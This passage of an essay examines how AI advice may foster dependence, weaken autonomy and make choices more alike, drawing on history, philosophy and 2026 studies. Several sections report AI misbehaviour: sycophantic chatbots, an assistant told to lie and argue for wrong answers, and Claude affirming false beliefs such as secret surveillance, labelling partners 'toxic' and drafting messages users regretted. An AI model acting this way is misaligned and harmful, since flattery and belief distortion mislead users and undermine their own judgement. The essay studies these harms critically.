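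A patron's favours seldom prepared a client to manage alone. The client repaid each favour with service, which gave him a claim to another favour and put him in debt again. Roman clients were legally free, yet the tie usually passed from one generation to the next. A tenant farmer could become dependent in the same way. If his landlord lent him rice after a bad harvest and he repaid it with labour, he had less time for his own field and was more likely to need another loan.

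### What gives a patron power

The political scientist James C. Scott (1972) argues in *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* that a patron has power over a client when the patron controls something the client needs, no rival will supply it, and the client cannot do without it. An AI advisor only partly meets these conditions.

Price gives AI companies less control than a landlord had, because the major chatbots have free versions and most users don't need anyone's favour to get advice. But the companies set prices and usage limits and decide which models to keep running. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 for the last of its four experiments because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Someone who has confided in a particular model for a year can lose it in the same way. A price rise would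 hurt people who can't afford a professional more than it would hurt a nurse whose union has a lawyer.

Competition weakens the companies' position further. A Roman client who courted a second patron might offend the first, whereas a chatbot user can put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in one evening. Being able to switch protects users from depending on any one company, but not from depending on chatbots in general. For example, a man who can't write to his girlfriend without ChatGPT would still need a chatbot if he switched to Claude.

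Stored personal history makes it harder to switch advisors. After a year of conversations, ChatGPT may have summaries covering the nurse's sick parent, her debts and her last two jobs, while a rival would start with none of this. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard such a history is to replace. In the trial, run at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand, and the control group's had no personal information.

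Participants found both personalised chatbots much more personal than the ordinary one, and the questionnaire, which took a median of 26 minutes to fill in, worked about as well as the memory. A questionnaire could apparently replace a few days of conversation history in half an hour, although several years might be much harder to replace. The stored history may also encourage people to add to it. The number of personal details disclosed rose faster from day to day in the memory group than in the control group, even though both groups described their conversations as equally intimate.

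### Repeated use and personalisation

The DeepMind trial also helps separate the effects of personalisation from those of daily use. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and competent, and became more willing to take its advice. These daily changes were small, and personalisation did not make closeness or perceived usefulness grow faster.

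On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory version had nothing to remember that day, so the difference may come from the extra instructions the researchers gave both personalised versions, as they acknowledge. Willingness to take advice then rose faster in the questionnaire group than in the control group, which narrowed the gap.

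After the last conversation, the researchers tested for over-reliance. The chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many impossible suggestions they accepted. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than the control group, but accepting those was not a mistake. Personalisation therefore doesn't seem to have made people less critical. The test can't show whether five days of use made them less critical, because everyone took it only once and no group had spent the week without a chatbot.

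### Whether friends remain an alternative

Someone who gives up a chatbot can still ask a friend for advice if the friendship is close enough. After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. People in the questionnaire group did not become less comfortable. Akbulut and colleagues think a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person.

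That is a guess, and because every group used AI, it is unclear whether the chatbot caused the fall. One day's conversation was about personal boundaries, and the suggested topics included a relationship that drains the participant's energy. A week of these conversations might make anyone warier of confiding in people, though the questionnaire group discussed the same things.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a longer trial with 1,364 people in the US. Over three weeks, most of them had twelve conversations about personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had set to agree with them, stay neutral or challenge them. A control group had no conversations.

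At the end of the trial, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others.

The drop in satisfaction seems to come from how well the chatbot compared with real people at making users feel understood. Those with the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 40% of the drop. Users felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, so a company wouldn't need a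 stored history to produce this effect.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot left people expecting that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. These effects could plausibly lead people to call friends and relatives less often, but in the three-week trial people were not yet spending less time together.

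Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering AI with neutral AI, so the satisfaction result doesn't show that using a chatbot is worse for friendships than not using one. They also chose problems in which the person was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery probably matters less when someone asks which of two flats to rent.

### Losing skill and confidence

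The evidence on skill and confidence comes mainly from users' own accounts. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) gave a written questionnaire to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots.

The participants described all three routes. A programmer noticed their coding skills fading as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing the chatbot's. One person felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Another felt "almost helpless" without one when facing a new problem, though they knew they could learn new things unaided, so they seem to have lost confidence rather than ability. Some described other people they considered dependent, and one said that relationships suffered because people were "consulting people less".

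People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet even the self-described dependent users mostly disagreed with the statements on standard scales for AI dependence. They typically disagreed with "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and most gave the lowest possible score when asked if losing access would be unbearable.

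Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, which borrow heavily from research on addiction, miss what dependence is like for these users. This is plausible because a person can lose the ability to plan a week and still feel no craving for a chatbot. But some participants may have used "dependent" to mean only that they used chatbots a lot. Nobody tested the participants' skills, so the programmer's account is evidence of worry rather than of a measured decline in skill.

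Confidence also affects how people respond to bad advice. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. For the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer with everyone.

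| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students told the right answers after each discussion | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 67% persuaded | 38% persuaded |
| **Always wrong** | 21% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students who had learned that the assistant was always wrong mostly ignored it. Without that feedback, almost half gave up a correct answer on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record helped. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as making more errors than the consistently right one, but they followed its advice just as often.

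In all four experiments, people who were less sure of their own answer were easier to persuade. Someone who has lost confidence is therefore likely to defer more, which gives them less practice at trusting their own judgement. Trust in the assistants also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so a user who notices none may never see a reason to try a rival advisor, even when plenty are available.

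Life choices seldom provide the feedback those students got. The nurse won't know for months whether the new job suits her, and if it goes badly, the cause may be a difficult manager rather than the advice. On the other hand, the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which is not how developers intend ordinary chatbots to behave. The nurse can also draw on knowledge of her own life, which would not help anyone answer a physics question.

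### What a few weeks cannot show

Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. The effects would probably have to level off eventually, because if satisfaction kept falling by 0.19 points every three weeks, it would drop by more than three points in a year, which is over half the scale. But the decline could stop within a month, before anyone noticed a difference, or continue for two years and become large enough to end friendships. People might also tire of the flattery and go back to their friends.

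The apprentices show that an early look can mislead. A researcher who visited London households only in the second year of each contract would have found most apprentices still there and missed the later departures. Three weeks is less than 1% of a seven-year term. Skills may also fade slowly. Someone who already knows how to budget could go a long time without practice before the loss mattered.

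Longer studies would have other problems. Researchers can't easily assign people to use or avoid chatbots for five years, and over that time the models, the users and their friendships would all change. People who were already losing touch with friends might use chatbots more, which would make it look as if the chatbots had caused the loss of contact.

A more direct test would be to take the chatbot away after some months and see how people coped with a new decision. Neither the DeepMind trial nor the one by Ibrahim and colleagues did this. They measured attitudes that might lead to dependence, such as closeness and comfort with asking friends, but not whether people could still manage alone.

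### Leaning on others and learning from them

People have always relied on others, often without harm. Nobody expects a patient to learn surgery, and a man who leaves the tax return to his wife may have divided the housework sensibly. On this view, a nurse who needs AI to read a contract is no more cause for worry than one who needs a lawyer.

This is a good reply when the help is reliable and easy to replace. It is weaker for skills that people need nearly every day, such as judging whether a friend is upset or deciding what to say to them. A person who needs a lawyer twice in ten years loses little by not knowing the law, but someone who needs a chatbot to answer every message from their partner will have trouble when the two talk in person.

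An advisor can also teach. A chatbot could explain which clauses in a contract matter, let the nurse mark up the next contract herself, and then correct her mistakes, as a good master would. One young adult in the study by Milton and colleagues said that a chatbot's constructive feedback had helped them communicate better and be more social.

Whether people learn depends partly on what they ask for and which advisor they choose. The young adults who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, so wanting to learn evidently didn't prevent them from feeling dependent. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of their chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to. Those who preferred the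 challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

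## Autonomy: whether the choice is still the person's own

A nurse who could manage without a chatbot may still take a job that the chatbot chose more than she did. The worry then is about her autonomy, which means governing her life by her own values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what makes values and reasons a person's own, so someone who takes advice can be autonomous on one account and not on another.

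### Using one's own judgment

Kant argued in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) that many adults remain immature because, though intelligent enough to think for themselves, they prefer someone else's guidance out of laziness or lack of courage. Such a person relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a physician for his diet. Kant imagined him reasoning, "I have no need to think, if only I can pay." The guardians of these people, he wrote, keep them in leading-strings, the straps once used to hold up toddlers, and warn them that walking alone is dangerous, though he thought they would learn to walk after a few falls.

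Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot which job to take and accepts its good answer without wondering why it is good. She fails Kant's test, even though nobody forced her and the job suits her. A colleague who asks for the arguments, finds a weak one and then reaches the same answer would pass.

The physician is the weakest of Kant's examples, because a physician mostly supplies knowledge that a man lacks, while a pastor who acts as his conscience takes over a judgment he could make himself. Kant was chiefly concerned with religion, where he considered this kind of immaturity most harmful. The nurse's question depends partly on knowledge she lacks and partly on her own conscience. She can take the rents in the other city on trust, but how much she owes a sick parent is for her to judge.

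John Stuart Mill valued judgment as an ability that people develop by using it. In the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty*, he argued that someone who lets others choose their way of life needs only the ability to imitate. He quoted the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that the purpose of a human life was the "highest and most harmonious development of his powers". Mill accepted that others might guide a person well and keep them from harm, but asked what that person would be worth compared with someone who chose for themselves. His objection therefore applies even when the advisor chooses better.

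Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that when an AI system offers ready-made answers, the user still chooses, but gets less practice in working out what the answers could be. The essay also points out that after autopilot arrived, pilots kept some of their judgment by supervising it and setting its limits. A user could do the same by telling a chatbot which considerations matter before asking it to compare two jobs.

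### Endorsing one's own values

Many people live by their own values without much deliberation. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, imagines a talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without weighing it against music. She could explain the choice if someone asked, and Colburn thinks that is enough to make it autonomous.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy in 1988 as a capacity to reflect on one's immediate desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of deeper preferences and values. Suppose a woman wants to send her former partner a furious message at midnight, but also wants to be someone who doesn't do that. If a chatbot talks her out of it, she may have governed herself better than if she had acted on impulse.

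The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a harder case, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account she seems autonomous if she suppresses her reluctance, but many people would say the reluctance is more truly hers.

Dworkin had an answer, because he also required that a person's deeper values not come from hypnosis, manipulation or anything else that subverts their ability to reflect. He admitted that he could not say in general which influences do this. Colburn proposes a partial rule. An influence is covert, and undermines autonomy, if it could no longer explain the person's commitment once they knew about it. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. A viewer who buys ice cream thinks she wants it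 because it is delicious. If she learns about the frames, she will either find another reason to want it or reject the desire.

This rule separates flattery from argument quite well. If a user believes in her business plan because a chatbot praised it, then learns it would have praised the opposite plan just as warmly, the praise no longer supports her belief. But if the chatbot tells the nurse to stay near her parent because she won't get these years back, that reason can still persuade her when she knows exactly how it influenced her.

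### Autonomy through other people

Many feminist philosophers object to equating autonomy with self-sufficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes how the idea has traditionally suggested independence and an individualistic view of people. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects alternatives. On these accounts, people learn to judge for themselves through relationships, and bad relationships can damage that ability.

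Suppose two women each ask their own mother about a suitor. One mother asks what her daughter thinks, disagrees with some of it and takes the reply seriously. The other has ridiculed her daughter's opinions for twenty years. Both daughters marry the man their mother prefers and say they agree with the choice. The second daughter's agreement means less, because she may never have learned to trust her own judgment.

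Some relational theorists think Friedman's obedient wife could be autonomous if she had reflected properly, while others think servile values are incompatible with autonomy, no matter how she came to hold them.

On either view, asking for advice does not by itself threaten autonomy. A chatbot could draw out the second daughter's opinions and treat them as worth discussing, which her mother failed to do. It would do this badly if it agreed with everything she said, because she would not learn which of her judgments hold up when challenged.

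### The kind patron

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over their choices, even if that power is never used. He calls this domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that the idea comes from Roman thought, in which a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. In an interview with Persuasion, he gives the example of Britain's American colonies in the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, an unpopular tax, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained that Parliament was still their boss, even if it was a "kindly boss" for the moment.

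Pliny was a kind patron when he let Suetonius decline an officer's post. For Pettit, Suetonius's freedom also depended on what would have happened if Pliny had taken offence. Suetonius was fairly secure if he could have found another patron, but less free if his career depended on Pliny's goodwill, even though he had that goodwill at the time. Someone who equates freedom with the absence of interference would conclude that he lost nothing in either case.

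A chatbot company has much less power than that over most users, but someone who confides only in the chatbot depends on the company to run it considerately. On Pettit's account, that dependence is a danger even if the advice is honest and the user thinks it through carefully.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny sympathises with much of this but doubts that freedom explains it. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he traces the complaint against the kind master to the slave's inferior position. If he is right, the Roman client's case differs from the chatbot user's, because a client waiting in his patron's hall every morning was visibly an inferior and a chatbot user normally is not. Other critics object that if the mere possibility of interference makes a person unfree, nobody is ever free, because a large enough group could always combine against anyone.

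### When deciding counts for more than deciding well

Raz's independence condition reserves some decisions for the person affected, even when an advisor meets his normal justification condition. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that the independence condition mainly protects autonomy, which Raz understood as partly creating one's own life. People who commit to a project or a relationship give themselves new reasons. If the nurse devotes herself to hospice work, for instance, its successes and failures come to matter to her in a new way. An advisor cannot simply look up those reasons beforehand, because they depend partly on her choice.

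A simple calculation, which is not Raz's own, shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose again that the nurse picks the better option 60% of the time and her advisor does so 70% of the time. If the better option is worth B more to her than the worse one, following the advisor gains her 0.1B on average. She should defer only if 0.1B is greater than v, the value to her of making the decision herself.

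For a choice between savings accounts, v is close to zero, so even a small gain is worth having. For a marriage, v is large, but so is B, because a bad husband does far more harm than a bad savings account. So a decision's importance is not enough to show that people should make it alone. The case for deciding alone is strongest when all the options are decent and the person's commitment will do much to make one of them good.

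Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), also denied that deferring means giving up one's self-reliance, because people use their own judgment to recognise whom they should follow. Kirby argues that this works only if they have a reliable belief that the authority would serve them better. He finds that Raz elsewhere seems to accept authority over people who hold no such belief. A nurse who has watched a senior colleague advise people well for ten years has good grounds for following her. If she follows a chatbot only because it writes confidently, her grounds are much weaker and she has hardly used her own judgment.

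### The argument for erosion

These ideas support an argument that AI advice could gradually reduce people's control over their own lives. A choice is a person's own only if it rests on values they would endorse. People who ask an AI how to get what they want may also pick up an idea of what to want, perhaps without noticing. If this happens often enough, they could end up in a career, a marriage and a city that reflect somebody else's values.

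The endorsement requirement needs some repair before it can support this conclusion. After a year of advice, the nurse may sincerely endorse ambitions that she picked up from a chatbot, even though her old values would count against her new life. It would be wrong to side with the old values automatically, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as after a friendship or an illness. Colburn's rule is more useful here because it treats her ambitions as her own if she would keep them after learning how she acquired them.

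An advisor can supply values. A chatbot needs only arithmetic to work out which of two jobs leaves more money after rent, but to recommend whether someone should quit, it has to give some weight to pay, security and enjoyment. Anthropic uses this example to show how a person who cares most about creative work might start to think mainly about titles and pay during the conversation. But a user can notice the chatbot's weights and reject them, especially if the chatbot states them. We would need evidence to know whether users often fail to notice them.

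### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper in which Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

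Researchers measured the potential for each kind of distortion because a transcript seldom reveals someone's deeper values. A doctor has this potential with a patient because the doctor controls access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses that position.

One AI model removed conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". These are the approximate rates that Anthropic gives:

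| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | The AI confirms false or doubtful beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Value judgments** | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions** | The user leaves value-laden decisions or wording to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

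At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing things. These beliefs were usually about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In the more serious cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to claims of secret surveillance, and users built further claims on its answer. On questions of value, it tended to judge people's characters, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes telling users to leave them. When users had to act, it most often wrote the whole message or plan for them. These conversations usually did not escalate, and users came back for help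 with each new step.

Users mostly asked for all this. Some sought Claude's permission for basic decisions, and one group of heavily reliant users asked it questions such as whether to shower or eat first. The researchers rated about one in 3,900 conversations as severe for treating the AI as an authority. Most users who deferred in this way treated Claude as a mentor or expert, and fewer treated it as an owner or master. The classifier also picked up people who cast themselves as the master and Claude as the servant, so the category is rough.

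Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual distortion. In about 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In about 0.018%, or roughly 270, they had taken an action that did not fit their values. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

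These figures are probably too low, because they count only people who returned to the same conversation and mentioned what had happened. Regret is also an imperfect sign that a choice wasn't the person's own. Many of the messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and people tend to disown words that fail. A man whose love letter was written by Claude and succeeded would have no reason to complain to it, although the letter was no more his own than one that failed.

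The researchers found no sign of actual distortion of users' values in this sample. This fits the premise that people may not notice such distortions, but it fits equally well with distortions being rare, because the method relied on users to recognise changes in their own values.

### Why people approve of these conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions, had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that people had acted or made judgments against their values, but still above average when people had adopted false beliefs.

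This is some of the best evidence that people may not notice. Someone who sends a bad message soon sees the reply, but a false belief about a sister's motives may never be clearly refuted. Still, people who press a feedback button are not typical, and those who bring Claude an emotional problem may be more grateful for any answer than those who want help with a spreadsheet. The researchers had no ratings of other answers to the same questions.

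The researchers also tested whether training on human preferences encourages disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over from the user, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the highest-scoring answers. Selecting answers this way did not change the rate of disempowering answers much in either direction. Ordinary preference training may therefore do little to cause or remove the behaviour in such cases.

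In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models, in the people who use them or in who leaves ratings.

The ratings are also fairly imprecise. The AI classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale one level can separate "moderate" from "severe". Because the data treat each conversation separately, the study cannot show the last step of the erosion argument, in which many small deferrals together shape a person's life. The researchers think this could happen, since a person who acts on distorted values may end up in circumstances that reflect them. But people also correct themselves, and those who regretted their messages may have written the next one without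 AI.

The paper's main limitation is that it covers only part of what philosophers mean by autonomy. It does not count deference as disempowerment, since children properly defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which another person leads. It counts the loss of a skill only if people need that skill to see clearly or live by their values, so someone who can navigate by GPS but not by the stars has lost nothing important. A nurse who accepts a good answer without thinking would count as fully empowered if the answer fits her values. Kant would still object that she had not thought for herself, and Pettit would ask who controls the chatbot.

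### Choosing in the shadow of a prediction

An AI system may affect a choice without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take Box B alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

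In the first experiment, 41% of people gave up the sure dollar when they wrongly thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger experiment, the shares were 42% to 45% with a fake AI prediction and 15% with a random process.

Giving up the dollar isn't necessarily foolish. Someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may treat taking only Box B as a sign that the box is full. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, then on this reasoning taking Box B alone is worth 3p dollars, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars. Box B alone is worth more only if p is above two-thirds.

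But participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both boxes. People who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who kept it did. Some of them must have given above-average estimates, but many seem to have deferred to the prediction more than their own beliefs justified.

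Repeated disappointment weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. Nearly 31% of this group still took only Box B in the last round. As others switched to both boxes, the AI's fixed prediction came true more often, which could make it seem better at predicting than it was.

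Predictions by human experts can have this effect too. When 303 people read stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work, 11% gave up the sure benefit when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI made one and 37% when a human expert did. Napier's clients might have reacted similarly. If Napier told a man that he would marry in three or four years, the man might have stopped looking for a wife until then.

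Naito and Shirado conclude that predictions can narrow the futures people consider. That goes somewhat further than their results, since they measured a choice between two options and never asked which futures people had in mind. The stakes were also tiny. Still, participants gave up money without anyone trying to change their values, whereas the erosion argument assumes that an advisor changes choices by supplying values. A chatbot that tells a woman she will never leave her husband might also influence her choice, even if it offers no view on whether she should.

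### Choosing to defer

One objection to the erosion argument is that people may freely choose to let others decide. A monk who vows to obey his abbot may have thought harder about his life than most people do about theirs. On Dworkin's account he can be autonomous, because he endorses his obedience. Kant was stricter, and allowed people to postpone thinking for themselves for a limited time but not to renounce it for good. Mill similarly held that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because this would destroy the freedom that made the choice worth respecting.

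Someone who asks a chatbot to plan their meals has made no such sacrifice and can stop tomorrow. So the objection holds when people choose to defer, know roughly how much they are handing over and can take it back. It is less convincing when they gradually start deferring without realising it, as some of the people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues seem to have done.

Elders pose a different problem for the argument because they shaped people's values far more deeply than a chatbot does. A girl in fifteenth-century Norfolk learned what made a good husband from the mother who would later choose hers. Everyone's values come partly from other people, so a choice can still be a person's own when others have shaped the values behind it.

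Colburn and Dworkin both accept that everyone's values have outside sources and object only to certain kinds of influence. By that standard, some elders did worse than chatbots, because a child could not easily question the people who fed her, while an adult who consults Claude already has values to test its advice against. But the child could usually see whose values her elders were teaching, and she might have had an aunt who disagreed with them. It is harder to know whose values a chatbot's answer reflects, because they come from its training text, its raters and its developers.

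### Wanting only what is available

The political theorist Jon Elster raised a deeper difficulty in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is that people's preferences can change unconsciously to fit the options available. He called these adaptive preferences. For example, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people knowingly adjust their wishes to what they can have. Colburn explains the difference with his rule about covert influence. The fox thinks he dislikes the grapes for their taste, and he could not keep thinking so if he knew the real reason was that they were out of reach.

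A daughter who cannot refuse her parents' choice of husband may come to despise love matches without realizing that her lack of choice is the reason. Her sister may know that she has little choice, and set out to value the kindness and good sense of the man her parents have found. Both end up content and would score the same on a survey of marital satisfaction, although only the sister knows why she is content.

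People's own values may be the product of a narrow life, which complicates the claim that AI advisors take people away from those values. Suppose Friedman's obedient wife asks a chatbot how to stop resenting the dishes. If it helps, it strengthens a wish to obey that she may hold only because she never had an alternative. If it tells her that she deserves better, it replaces her values with its own. Sharma and colleagues want AI systems to help people discover their own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences, but the wish to obey may be her most lasting principle.

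A chatbot could narrow her options further by suggesting only ways to be more patient. It would do better to ask what she would want if the choice were open, and to tell her how other couples divide the work and what she could live on if she left. After that conversation, she might no longer wish to obey. If she still did, there would be less reason to doubt that the wish was her own.

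## Conformity: whether advisors make lives more alike

Friedman's obedient wife probably had neighbours who also obeyed their husbands. They may have feared what people would say if they didn't, or they may all have taken advice from the same priest. Or each may already have been inclined to obey and confided in a friend who agreed with her.

People who worry that AI will make everyone the same often confuse conformity pressure, shared sources and confirmation. Conformity pressure uses reward or sanction to push people towards what others do or approve of. A shared source makes people alike without any penalty, because they all get the same answer. Confirmation reinforces what people already leaned towards, so it makes them alike only if they leaned the same way, and it can also drive them apart. For example, if two sisters quarrel and each asks a chatbot who was right, it may tell each sister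 that she was.

### Gossip, wills and searches

Elders and guilds relied mainly on pressure, and the easiest form was gossip. Where people married, borrowed and hired among themselves, a family with a bad name could lose a match or a loan. In early modern France, neighbours who disapproved of a marriage, such as one between an old widower and a young girl, sometimes gathered outside the couple's house at night and banged pots and pans. A father who liked his daughter's choice might still have refused it because of what the village would say about him.

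Parents had more to lose by disinheriting a son, but they seldom had to do it, because one disinherited son warned every other son in the parish. Church authorities used inheritance in a similar way. *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, by Passmore and Watts, reports that a ban on marriages between third cousins, issued at Douci in 874, barred the children of incestuous marriages from succession.

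Guild inspections made their members' work more alike. From 1478, London's goldsmiths had to bring their wares to Goldsmiths' Hall for testing and marking. This uniformity helped buyers, who couldn't judge the purity of silver by eye. But inspectors could also object to new methods that threatened their own trade.

### Kinship and conformity

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, tested whether people conform more in societies with stronger ties among relatives. To measure these ties, they used rates of cousin marriage and a kinship intensity index that combines five customs: a preference for marrying cousins, polygamy, extended families living together, clans, and marriage within the community. They compared countries on five measures of conformity and obedience.

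| Measure | Countries | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| **Asch task** | 16 | How often people go along with a group's wrong answer about the length of a line |
| **Tightness** | 32 | How closely people think others police norms through social pressure and reputation |
| **Tradition** | 78 | How much importance people give to tradition |
| **Proper behaviour** | 78 | How important people think it is to avoid doing what others say is wrong |
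| **Obedience** | 109 | Whether people think it important to teach children obedience |

In the Asch task, several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. The correct answer is obvious, so someone who repeats the wrong one is probably following the group.

More intensive kinship went with more conformity on every measure except proper behaviour, which showed no relationship. The other correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.72 in absolute size. The evidence is weakest for the two measures closest to gossip, proper behaviour and tightness. The tightness result comes from a few, mostly European countries and was not consistently significant.

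Schulz and colleagues trace these differences to the medieval Western church, which banned marriage between cousins and weakened Europe's kin groups. They acknowledge that this is hard to prove without a natural experiment. Related societies also share many customs, so the 148 countries are not independent tests. When Passmore and Watts used a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry, the estimated drop in kinship intensity per century under the church shrank from 0.23 to 0.06 standard deviations.

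le Bris and Gay (2023), in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, argue that western European families were already small and independent before the church's rules. In their account, more complex families spread outwards from the early centres of farming, and western Europe was too far away to be much affected. Distance from those centres predicted kinship intensity better than exposure to the church did. Neither one significantly predicted how much people valued obedience in children once the researchers allowed for differences between continents and in geography.

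These criticisms mostly concern the church's role. The link between kinship and conformity still holds, but it is a correlation. Poverty, for instance, could lead people both to live with relatives and to avoid offending them.

### One advisor for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people each face a 20% chance of getting bad advice about a job. If they have separate advisors who make mistakes independently, bad advice will mislead about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. If they all ask one advisor that gives everyone the same answer, there is an 80% chance that it misleads nobody and a 20% chance that it misleads all 100. The average is 20 in both cases, and each person's risk is the same.

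The difference matters because people learn from one another. Someone who gets bad advice from a separate advisor can compare notes with about 80 people who got good advice. If all 100 made the same mistake, nobody could notice it. Some mistakes also do more harm when many people make them together. A hundred nurses who move to the same city will push up its rents and compete for the same posts, much as Danish jobseekers competed when most of them received online recommendations. On the other hand, a developer who finds a fault in a shared advisor can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a hundred separate human advisors.

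Chatbots fall between these extremes because they don't give everyone the same answer. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the standard deviation is √(16 × (1 + 99r)). When r is 0.1, this is about 13, more than three times the figure for independent advisors. A group can therefore lose much of the protection of separate advice even when its members' errors are only weakly correlated.

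### How similar the models' answers are

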